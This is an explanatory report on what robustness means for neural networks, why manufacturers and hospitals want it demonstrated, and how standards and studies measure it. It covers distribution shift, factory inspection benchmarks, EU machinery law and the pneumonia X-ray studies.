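# Robustness of neural networks: what it means, why industry wants it demonstrated, and how that is done

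## What robustness means for a neural network

Robustness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. Performance is how well the system does its task, as measured by some metric. For a system that inspects metal castings, the metric might be the share of defective castings that it detects. Robustness is a concern for every machine, but more so for neural networks than for most, because nobody writes down the rules by which a network sorts its inputs, so nobody can tell from those rules where they will fail. Standards bodies and lawmakers count robustness among the properties that make AI trustworthy. Their definitions are broad, and much of the work of showing that a network is robust consists of narrowing them into something that can be checked.

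### Training, testing and the limits of a test score

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is a technical report on robustness assessment from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a neural network as a set of simple processing elements connected by weighted links. Each element applies a non-linear function, such as a threshold, to the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The weights on the links are adjustable. The casting inspector takes in the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph and outputs two probabilities, one for "sound" and one for "defective". The system reports the label with the higher probability.

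A training algorithm runs photographs with known labels, called the training data, through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this many times. A good score on the training data is little evidence that the network will do well on new photographs, since a large network can fit even random noise perfectly. Developers therefore split their data at random into three portions, as *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes. They fit the weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings and compare candidate networks, and hold back the test data until the end to estimate how often the finished network errs on photographs that weren't used to develop it. A network that does well on the test data *generalises*.

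The estimate holds only for new data drawn independently from the same distribution as the existing data, a condition called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. A random split makes the test fair by ensuring that the test data meet this condition, but the test then gives little evidence about data collected under other conditions. Suppose that all the photographs date from March and show castings from one mould, under one lamp. The training and test photographs then share these conditions, so a score of 99 per cent is good evidence about that mould and that lamp, but hardly any evidence about a new lamp in July. Grote, Genin and Sullivan start from the same observation in *Reliability in Machine Learning*: models with impressive accuracy under training conditions often fail in unexpected ways once people put them to use.

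### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) repeats a standard example. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can reach a near-perfect test score by treating grass as the sign of a cow. The test does not expose this, because grass and cows appear together in the test photographs too. The network then fails on photographs of cows away from grass.

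Some shifts change the link between the inputs and the right answer, which may not be visible in a picture. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model trained on data from 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough or a lost sense of smell had become a less common sign of it. A system can also cause a shift itself, as when loan applicants learn what a credit model rewards and adjust their finances.

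An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make the network err. In the standard example, which Hornischer recalls, image classifiers can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a small, deliberately chosen sticker on it. According to the explanation that Freiesleben and Grote report as dominant, the cow and stop sign errors have the same cause. Training rewards the use of any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that have nothing to do with what makes a cow a cow, and some that people cannot make sense of. An attacker looks for such patterns and alters them. Attacks also carry over from one model to another, so an attacker does not need to see the inside of the network under attack. Defences existed when Freiesleben and Grote wrote, but each tended to work only against certain attacks.

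### Where robustness stands among its neighbours

Three well-known lists of what makes AI trustworthy place robustness at different levels. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI as requiring trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and technically robust. Robustness is therefore a top-level requirement, and the guidelines' more detailed requirement of "technical robustness and safety" also covers accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places robustness one level lower, with accuracy under the heading "valid and reliable", while safety has its own heading and security shares one with resilience. Robustness is lowest in ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, where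 it is a sub-characteristic of reliability, like availability and fault tolerance. The draft second edition, *Software engineering* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), leaves it there. A supplier who promises "robustness" in the expert group's sense is therefore promising much more than one who uses the term as ISO/IEC 25059 does.

The lists group the terms differently, but the terms have distinct meanings. ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a trustworthiness vocabulary, lists accuracy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety and security separately, and a system can easily have one without another.

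Robustness differs from accuracy. Suppose network A labels 99 per cent of castings correctly under the factory lamp and 70 per cent at dusk, while network B labels 90 per cent correctly in both conditions. A is more accurate under the lamp, but B is more robust to dim light, and which one a factory should buy depends on whether it will ever need to inspect castings in dim light. Robustness must also be more than generalisation in the i.i.d. sense, since network A generalises well in that sense. NIST nevertheless gives "generalizability" as another name for robustness, understandably, since many researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" to mean good performance on data unlike the training data. Freiesleben and Grote prefer to keep the terms apart. They argue that "out-of-distribution generalisation" leaves open which new distributions count and how large a drop in performance is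 acceptable, and that it concerns only performance, whereas one can also ask whether a network's individual predictions, or the explanations that accompany them, are robust. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that current evaluations still mostly measure robustness through generalisation, with metrics such as accuracy, and that this practice lacks a theoretical justification.

BIS, the Indian standards bureau, ties reliability to confidence that a system will run without failures for a specified period. An inspection system in a windowless hall with constant conditions may run for three years without a failure, and nobody will have learned how it performs in daylight. Conversely, a network may maintain its performance in every light but run on a computer that crashes once a week. Resilience is the ability to recover from failure. A system that fails whenever the lens fogs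 up, but works again a minute after someone wipes it, is resilient but not robust to fog.

Robustness is distinct from security and safety, which ISO/IEC 25059 treats as separate characteristics, each with its own sub-characteristics. A network can be robust to changes in lighting even if any employee can copy or overwrite its files, and one with excellent access controls can still fail at dusk. Robustness and security overlap in adversarial examples, which are both changed inputs and attacks, but the EU's AI Act lists robustness and cybersecurity as distinct requirements. An inspection network that stops the line at the slightest doubt may never let a dangerous part through, but it is not robust if dim light brings its work to a standstill. A robust network that controls a press without a guard is still a danger to anyone standing next to it.

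### "Under any circumstances"

Most later documents use the definition from the 2021 ISO/IEC technical report, which defines an AI system as robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the definition is meant to be broad enough to include hardware failure.

Read literally, the definition excludes every useful system. If the lens of the inspection camera is covered, the photograph is black whether the casting is sound or cracked, and no network can recover information that never reached it. A well-designed system could detect the black picture and call a human inspector, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of a further standard on statistical methods, allows for robustness by organisational means of this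 kind. In that case, the factory maintains its performance with the inspector's help, but the network has still failed.

Covering the lens does not affect a network that labels every casting "sound". If 2 per cent of castings are defective, the network is right 98 per cent of the time but detects no defects, and this stays the same in dim light, fog and total darkness. The definition does not rule it out, since a level of performance can be maintained at zero. The draft standard excludes such a network by treating robustness as building on an existing performance property. Freiesleben and Grote require good i.i.d. generalisation first, and remark that for a model without it, "robustness is the least of its problems". Anyone who claims robustness therefore also has to state the starting level of performance and show that it is good enough for the job.

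TS 5723 has a milder wording, which NIST adopted, that requires a system to maintain its performance under "a variety of circumstances". A real system can meet this requirement, but working under two different lamps would be enough. The first wording is too strict, this one requires very little, and neither specifies which circumstances to test. ISO/IEC 25059 softens the first wording differently, by defining robustness as the *degree* to which a system can maintain correct results under any circumstances. This allows for partial robustness, but there is no obvious way to count how many of all possible circumstances a system has handled.

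The ISO/IEC phrase "any circumstances" is evidently not meant literally, since the draft on statistical methods repeats it and then introduces the *domain of use*, the set of inputs and conditions that the system is meant to handle. *In-domain robustness* concerns unusual conditions within the domain, and *out-of-distribution robustness* concerns inputs or conditions that lie outside it or are distributed differently. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German of Germany. A poor microphone or a rare loanword tests its in-domain robustness, and Austrian German tests its out-of-distribution robustness. A user base that is 80 per cent male also tests out-of-distribution robustness if the intended one is evenly split, although every speaker belongs to the domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrians does not commit its maker to serving them, but it lets users in Vienna know what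 performance to expect.

### Stable is not the same as robust

*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, defines *stability* as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. The standard also covers sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Asking whether a network is stable is more precise than asking how well it performs, and stability is often a good stand-in for robustness. For example, a sound casting is still sound when the light dims, so its label should not change. But a network can have either property without the other.

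A network that labels every casting "sound" is perfectly stable, because its output never changes. If a worn mould raises the share of defective castings from 2 to 20 per cent, the network's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 per cent. Measured by accuracy, then, it is stable but not robust to the change. The share of defects it detects is zero both before and after, so that metric shows no drop.

In the opposite case, a network's accuracy is robust to dimming but its output is not very stable. Suppose the network labels photographs of a thousand castings taken under a bright lamp, and then photographs of the same castings under a dim one. It mislabels 50 each time, but a different 50. Accuracy is 95 per cent under both lamps, although a hundred labels, a tenth of the total, have flipped. In some tasks, a constant output would be a fault. If a camera guides a robot arm, the network's estimate of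 a casting's position has to change when the casting moves. ISO/IEC therefore recommend stability as a criterion where the expected answer is known to stay similar across the domain, and advise against it for chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

A useful network cannot be stable everywhere, as Hornischer shows in a short proof. Suppose the network labels one photograph "sound" and another "defective", and that one can get from the first to the second by small steps, each of them a realistic photograph. Suppose also that the network is stable by a fixed margin, meaning that whatever label it gives a photograph, it gives to all realistic photographs within a certain distance. If the steps are shorter than that distance, each photograph has the same label as the one before it, so the last is labeled "sound", which contradicts the assumption that it was labeled "defective". If all realistic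 photographs are connected by such steps, a network with this kind of stability must therefore give them all the same label, like the useless inspector in the previous section.

The weak point of the proof is that it needs an unbroken chain of realistic photographs, which some tasks may not offer. Hornischer also gives a more general result that doesn't need the chain but makes other assumptions about what trustworthy behaviour involves. One way around these results is to let the margin vary from input to input, though Hornischer considers that notion too weak to be of much use. Another, which Hornischer finds more promising, is to require only that the label hold with a certain probability. A network that tells sound castings from defective ones has to change its output somewhere, and inputs close to that border will be fragile. It therefore makes sense for an evaluator to ask where the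 border runs and how many real castings lie near it, rather than ask for a network without one.

### Robustness as a relation

Freiesleben and Grote draw the consequence that robustness is never a property of a network taken alone. To say that something is robust, on their account, one has to specify four things. The *target* is what should hold steady, such as the share of defects detected. The *modifier* is what changes, such as the brightness of the lamp. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration (here a range of the modifier, which need not coincide with the whole domain of use), and the *tolerance* is the largest change in the target that one will accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

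d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between the target as it was and the target after the change. The expression "do(M = m)" comes from the study of causation, and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m and does not just wait to observe it there. The difference matters on a factory floor. If the inspector does worse in dim photographs, the reason may be that the night shift both dims the lamp and makes trickier castings. Dimming the lamp over the same castings separates the two.

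Suppose the inspection network detects 95 per cent of defects at the usual brightness of 600 lux, and the claim is that its detection rate stays within two percentage points of this from 300 to 900 lux. At 300 lux it detects 94 per cent, which is within the tolerance. At 850 lux glare reduces the rate to 91 per cent, so the claim is false, even if the lamp reaches 850 lux only once a year. Robustness requires the claim to hold at every value in the domain, whereas *uncertainty quantification* weights each scenario by its likelihood and can give a reassuring answer when the disaster is rare. If the tolerance were five points, or the domain ended at 800 lux, the claim might well be true of the same network under the same lamp. Whoever chooses the domain and the tolerance therefore has much influence over the verdict. The choice of d also matters, because an ordinary distance counts a five-point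 improvement as a failure of robustness, although few buyers would object to one.

The account also explains what is odd about the inspector that labels everything "sound". Lamp brightness has no effect on the share of defects it detects. Freiesleben and Grote point out that robustness is trivial and uninteresting when the modifier does not influence the target, so it is worth asking about only where the change could do damage. They also argue that the domain cannot include everything, because any model's performance drops under some conditions of use. By this scheme, the ISO definition looks incomplete, since it gives performance as the target and "any circumstances" as the domain but sets no tolerance.

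Tamponi and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, since a system that is robust in one context may not be in another. They also collect definitions so different that they may not describe a single subject. Researchers in computer vision have used the word for plain performance on held-out test data and for resistance to attack, and others have used it for insensitivity to errors in a model's own parameters. Freiesleben and Grote argue that these uses share a structure, because each names something that should hold steady and something that varies. That seems right, and it means that the word "robust" on its own, as a law or a brochure might use it, conveys about as much as "insured". A house is insured against something and up to some sum, and the word is useful in conversation only because everyone knows that a policy specifies these details.

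Even comparing the robustness of two networks requires specifying the conditions. If one network works reliably under all the conditions where the other does, and under some others too, it is more robust overall. More often, one copes better with dim light and the other with sensor noise. Someone then has to decide how much each condition matters for the job before either network can be called more robust overall.

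Once a robustness claim is specified, it needs evidence, which ISO/IEC classify by method. Statistical evidence is performance or failures measured on sampled data. It shows with some level of confidence whether, for example, the rate of missed defects stays below a threshold. Formal evidence is a mathematical proof that a property, such as an unchanged label, holds for every input in a defined set. Empirical evidence comes from field trials, observation and expert judgement, and shows to what extent the system works as intended in the situations where people tried it.

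## Why manufacturers want evidence of robustness

Manufacturers use neural networks to inspect products, predict when machines will need repair, guide robots and, in some machines, protect the people nearby. These networks learn from data recorded in particular places over a limited period, but they have to keep working as the factory changes. Several recent studies have measured how much these changes reduce performance. The losses are often large, which is the main reason to want evidence beyond an ordinary test score. It is harder to establish how many manufacturers ask for such evidence.

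### What the networks do and what changes around them

In visual inspection, a network sorts photographs of products into good and defective, as in the casting example. Defective products are often too rare to supply many training photographs, so many inspection networks are trained only on photographs of good ones and flag whatever looks different, which is called *anomaly detection*. In predictive maintenance, a network estimates from vibration or other sensor signals whether a bearing or a cutting tool is failing, so that the factory can replace it before it breaks. In robot guidance, a network uses a camera picture to locate a part so that the arm can pick it up. In a safety function, a network may detect a person who comes too close to a machine, so that the controller can stop the machine.

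Lighting is the most obvious thing that changes. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot at the Silverline factory in which strong overhead lamps caused glare and shadows on metal and glass products, which made defect detection worse. The engineers added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising lens to the camera, and retrained the network with photographs taken in the new light. This took several rounds of adjustment because the workers needed bright ambient light, while the camera needed soft, controlled light.

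The camera can have the same effect. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) points out that a new exposure setting, a different colour format, a hidden resizing step or a few dropped frames will change the network's input even if nobody touches the inspection software. New materials can also change the input, for instance when a new supplier's steel is shinier.

A second production line usually differs from the first in several ways at once. *Photovoltaic Defect Image Generator with Boundary Alignment Smoothing Constraint* (2025) found that pictures of solar cells from different lines varied in resolution, background brightness and the spacing of the grid lines on the cells. *Energy-Efficient Prediction in Textile Manufacturing* (2026) reports that lines in textile factories have different numbers and types of sensors, so a network may lack some of its usual inputs when it is moved to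 another line. Machines can also record the same quantity in different units. *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap* (2026) had to convert spindle speeds before moving a model from one milling machine to another, because one machine logged them in degrees per second and the other in revolutions per minute. Without the conversion, every spindle speed would have been wrong by a factor of six.

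### How much performance a move can cost

A damaged bearing leaves a pattern in a machine's vibration. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained a large network to recognise such patterns, using ten public data sets from different machines. The network classifies a bearing as normal or as having one of four kinds of fault. When the test data came from the same ten data sets as the training data, its accuracy was 99.40 per cent. The researchers then held out each data set in turn, training the network on the other nine and testing it on the one held out. Accuracy was below 50 per cent on nine of the ten, and on one of those it was 20.26 per cent, about the same as guessing among the five answers. The network was better at detecting whether a bearing had any fault, with accuracies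 between 63 and 91 per cent.

A few labelled examples from the new machine sometimes restored most of the lost accuracy. With five examples of each fault under each of up to three operating conditions, accuracy on the worst data set rose from 20.26 to 95.63 per cent. On two others it reached only 57 and 60 per cent. The researchers attributed this to the many combinations of speed and load in those data sets.

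A network could become less accurate when a familiar machine runs at a new speed. In one data set, accuracy at a speed missing from the training data was 87.84 per cent when that speed was the lowest and 62.92 per cent when it was the highest. Zou and colleagues conclude that the network performs adequately in conditions between those it was trained on and poorly beyond them. Their figures only partly support this, since accuracy at one intermediate speed in the same data set was even lower, at 56.84 per cent. A manufacturer who has tested a network at two speeds should therefore not assume that it works at every speed in between.

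*Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) suggests why such failures happen. On the milling machine that supplied the training data, its best network was 99 per cent accurate at judging whether a cutting tool was worn. On a second machine its predictions were inconsistent, and networks trained on more data from the first machine did worse than those trained on less. Wear showed up mainly in vibrations below 4,000 hertz on the first machine, but also at higher frequencies on the second. The extra training had probably made the networks rely more on vibration patterns specific to the first machine.

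*A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, by Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), provides the cleanest comparison for visual inspection. They took apart two used car gearboxes, photographed 46 components, and labelled 15,588 image patches as acceptable or not. They divided the same images into training and test data in different ways. With a random split, every fully trained network had an F1 score above 96 per cent. (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.) When the test data contained only a component type missing from the training data, average scores fell to between 63 and 71 per cent. The lamp and camera were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the drop. The mix of good and bad parts varied between component types, which may account for some of it, but most of the drop probably comes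 from unfamiliar shapes and defects.

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), researchers at the car parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested how well networks detect defective products when the photographs change but the products don't. They added noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and changes of perspective to photographs from twelve product categories. Their metric, AUROC, is the probability that a network gives a random defective product a higher anomaly score than a random good one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. The best network fell from 91.6 per cent on the clean photographs to 74.4 on the altered ones. Another network, RD4AD, fell from 90.7 to 48.6. The two clean scores were less than a point apart, so nobody could have told from them which network would cope better with the changes.

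The researchers chose how strong these artificial changes were, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to any particular factory. On photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, the best network lost only three points, from 84.8 to 81.8, though another lost 17. *SPARC* (2026) cautions about comparing scores from different benchmarks, because the products and defects differ as well as the conditions. Comparisons within a single benchmark still show substantial losses from new viewpoints and lighting.

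Some newer networks tolerate changes in lighting well. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), two versions of a recent inspection network lost 1.72 and 5.07 points of AUROC under one kind of changed lighting, and overexposed photographs caused no loss. On the measure for locating defects, however, the first version lost 9.26 points and the second 4.28. These figures are rough because each comparison used only 4 to 12 photographs of good products and one training run. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that an older network, tested on the same collection of photographs, lost 51.1 per cent of its score for locating defects when the lighting was mixed.

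A contest in semiconductor inspection shows how widely methods can differ. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams trained their systems on 1,492 wafer images and were tested on 2,323 images with different lighting, textures and defect sizes. Of the fourteen teams with valid results, two scored a perfect 1.000 at separating defective wafers from good ones, and the lowest scored 0.255. The lowest-scoring team was the best at outlining the defects. The results show that inspection networks do not necessarily fail under new conditions, but not how much performance they lose, because the contest did not test the systems under the original conditions.

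### The argument for demanding evidence

The argument starts from the claim that test scores do not predict performance in the field. The studies above support this for tests on a random split of the data, but not for every test, since Bauer and colleagues did reveal the weakness by testing on an unfamiliar type of component. Public benchmarks also seem to be a poor guide. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025), some of them from the manufacturer Bosch, tried several large general-purpose models on real factory images. Every model failed, although the same models did well on public data. The winners of the wafer contest, however, used newer general-purpose models successfully after training some of them for the task. Buyers therefore have more reason to ask what was in the test data than to dismiss test scores altogether.

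Another reason given for wanting evidence is that errors are expensive. A false alarm sends a good part to scrap or to a second inspection. A missed defect can lead to a recall or an injury, and Baitieva and colleagues report that in production it usually costs much more than a false alarm. They therefore also measured what share of good parts a network can clear while missing at most 2 per cent of defective ones. On one set of 5,000 real production images, the network with the best AUROC, 88.0, could clear only 16.5 per cent of the good parts. People would have to check the rest, so the factory would save little labour.

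The consequences of an error also depend on what happens next. At Silverline the engineers accepted the network's performance because an operator looked at every region it flagged. That protects against false alarms, but a defect that the network does not flag gets through unless the operator finds it independently. Human inspectors can also miss up to 25 per cent of certain kinds of defect, according to research that Baitieva and colleagues cite. A network with a known weakness may still be better than the inspectors it replaces, provided the manufacturer knows when the weakness will matter.

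Buyers cannot judge a neural network by looking inside it. ISO/IEC's overview of robustness assessment notes that neural networks are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly. A buyer can still run a trial on the factory's own line, which may be more informative than anything the supplier could provide, but the trial needs many defective parts. To be 95 per cent confident that a network misses fewer than 2 per cent of defects, the buyer has to show it at least 149 defective parts without a single miss. If one part in a thousand is defective, that means waiting for about 149,000 parts, and then repeating the trial under every lighting condition that matters. A small factory cannot spread this work across many customers the way a supplier can.

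The last part of the argument concerns contracts and insurance, and it rests more on incentives than on data. Suppose a supplier promises 99 per cent accuracy, the buyer replaces the lamp, and accuracy falls to 80 per cent. The two will probably disagree about whether the network or the lamp is at fault. A contract that names the permitted range of brightness and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy would settle the dispute, but neither side can sensibly sign it without measurements. An insurer has a similar problem when setting a premium. Evidence of robustness makes these agreements cheaper and clearer, but the parties can do business without it. The supplier can offer a refund after a trial period, and the insurer can exclude the risk or charge more until it has seen some claims.

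### Networks in safety functions

The argument for evidence of robustness is strongest where a network protects people. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives examples such as an autonomous anti-collision device and a vision system that detects humans. *Functional safety* is the discipline of making sure such functions work when needed. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, requires engineers to analyse the hazards, decide how much risk the function must remove, and assign the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

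Engineers then have to treat hardware and software differently. Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from records of component failures. Because software does not wear out, any faults are there from the start, so the standard calls for methods that prevent faults or find them before delivery. These include written specifications, code reviews and tests, with a trail from each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

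The usual methods of checking software work poorly for neural networks. Engineers use a network to recognise people because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a person looks like, so they cannot trace that requirement to particular weights. A reviewer can read millions of weights without finding the mistake. The usual measure of thorough testing, the share of the program that the tests have run, is of little use because a simple network carries out the same calculations for every picture, and a single test may run all of it. ISO/IEC describe the errors that adversarial examples expose as built-in malfunctions that are not simple to fix. Engineers usually have to retrain the network instead of correcting a line of code, and the retrained network may make new errors elsewhere.

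A network with a high test score can still fail often in use. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a network that is right about 99.99 per cent of them is wrong three or four times an hour. Most of these errors will do no harm, because nobody is in danger at that moment or because the system combines several pictures before it decides. But if the network misses a person in one picture because of poor light, it will probably miss them in the next one too, so combining pictures helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

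*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) discusses three ways to combine AI with safety functions. The AI can be part of the safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that an AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design and develop a safety function. With a conventional guard, safety often doesn't depend on the AI. If a light curtain stops a robot whenever someone reaches in, the network that guides the robot can fail without hurting anyone. The manufacturer still wants that network to be robust in order to maintain output.

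TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the scope of the guidance part covers the same three uses of AI. The examples part was still a committee draft in April 2026, when the period for comments closed. In the meantime, manufacturers who want to put a network into a safety function, and the people who assess it, have had to work from general principles.

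### The Machinery Regulation and the Digital Omnibus

In the EU, machines must also meet legal safety requirements. The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand the stresses and outside influences they will meet in operation, and it requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That phrase fits a network that keeps learning in use better than one whose weights the maker freezes before delivery, so people may disagree about which networks need an independent assessment.

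Under the original AI Act, a machine that used a neural network for a safety function could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so only a few articles of the Act still apply directly to machinery. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation itself. These must reflect the requirements in the AI Act, including robustness, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

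Manufacturers must still show that a safety network is robust, though the change spares them a second set of procedures. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation may also apply for up to a year and a half before its AI requirements do. The general safety requirements apply during that time, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers who want to avoid liability to assess risks by current technical standards and the state of science and technology, even before harmonised standards exist.

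Most inspection networks will probably fall outside these rules. The Omnibus defines a safety function by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and its recitals exclude quality control unrelated to safety. A network that looks for scratches on a casing is therefore not a safety component by its purpose. But a component also counts if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. In draft guidelines from May 2026, which Mondaq summarises, the Commission gave the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. Machinery manufacturers with a similar control network may not avoid the rules by describing its purpose as efficiency.

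### How strong the demand is

Surveys of firms give only limited support to the idea that lack of evidence is holding AI back. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) describes a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. It highlights lack of time, maintenance costs and gaps in skills as obstacles. The sample is not representative, and most of the firms use off-the-shelf products, so the results may have little bearing on networks on a production line.

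Surveys closer to industry have similar findings. *Perspectives on AI and generative AI in industry*, from the Luxembourg innovation agency Luxinnovation, lists difficulty collecting reliable data as a key barrier, especially in manufacturing, construction and transport. Firms also lacked expertise and had trouble finding worthwhile uses for AI. A G7 paper, *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), attributes low adoption in manufacturing and some other sectors partly to old systems and limited digital maturity. A firm that cannot collect reliable data will struggle to test whether a network is reliable.

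These answers may understate the demand for robustness. If a network fails whenever a factory changes a machine or a lamp, the factory has to collect new data and retrain it, and the manager who fills in the survey may call that a maintenance cost or a shortage of skills. The OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms* draws on a survey of 840 firms in the G7 countries and 167 in Brazil, which the OECD ran in 2022–23 with the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD. The survey may also have missed some demand because it covered firms that already used AI and left out those that had avoided it because they did not trust it.

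Meanwhile, adoption is growing quickly without such evidence. Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) found that 41 per cent of German firms with at least 20 employees used AI, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Bitkom represents the digital industry, which benefits from such news, and the figure includes all uses of AI, in offices as well as in factories. Even so, it suggests that firms in general are not waiting for certificates.

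Firms also disagree about regulation. The European Union justified the Omnibus partly by saying that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and it consulted stakeholders who wanted help with that burden. According to Mondaq, some in industry had hoped that following harmonised standards and checking their own products would take them out of the high-risk category. Independent assessment bodies have their own interest, since they earn money from tests, and the German association TÜV-Verband (2026) registered its lobbying on the Omnibus as work on their behalf.

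Some manufacturers' actions are better evidence of demand. Valeo and Bosch had their own staff help to test inspection networks on realistic data, and the results were unfavorable. Companies with a large stake in quality evidently find such tests worth their staff's time. The same company may well want a supplier to prove that a network is robust but object when a regulator asks it for the same proof about its own products, because then it has to do the work itself.

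## Why healthcare wants evidence of robustness

Hospitals use neural networks to find signs of disease in X-rays and other scans, to screen people for eye disease, and to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. As in factories, these networks learn from data recorded in a few places and then have to work in others, but here an error can leave a sick patient untreated. People who call for evidence of robustness in medicine often cite three studies, on pneumonia, sepsis and diabetic eye disease. Only the pneumonia study showed neural networks making worse diagnoses at a new hospital. The sepsis model was not a neural network, and some of its problems came from how its developer had defined sepsis. The main complaint about the eye-screening system was that it rejected too many photographs.

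### What changes from one hospital to the next

Patients differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The average age of patients was 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

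Equipment can vary even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards took portable X-rays with Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

Hospitals also differ in their routines and records. The sepsis model discussed below needs a complete blood count to give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, and some hospitals can run one faster than others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, points out that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field labelled "sex" when one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. The software will accept the hospital's data despite this mismatch.

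A change in disease prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, changes some measures of performance even if the network works exactly as before. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90 per cent of patients without pneumonia (its *specificity*). At Mount Sinai, where 34.2 per cent of the images showed signs of pneumonia, 82 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In Indiana, where 1.0 per cent did, only 8 per cent would be correct. A manufacturer who promises a certain share of correct alarms is therefore also assuming a certain prevalence among the hospital's patients.

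### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained networks of the same type on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They then tested each one on new images from the same hospitals and on images from elsewhere. They used AUROC, as some of the factory studies did, to measure how well each network distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it.

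| Training images | New images from the same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 80.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Both | 93.1% | – | 81.5% |

The network trained on both hospitals had a misleadingly high starting score, which is why it seems to lose the most, nearly 12 points, when it moves to Indiana. Pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so the network could rank patients in the combined data well by recognising where an image came from. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, scored 86.1 per cent. The network scored 80.5 per cent on the Mount Sinai images alone and 73.3 per cent on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. In Indiana it did slightly better than the other two, though within the margin of error.

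The researchers confirmed that a network could be trained to recognise the hospital. Theirs was right about more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

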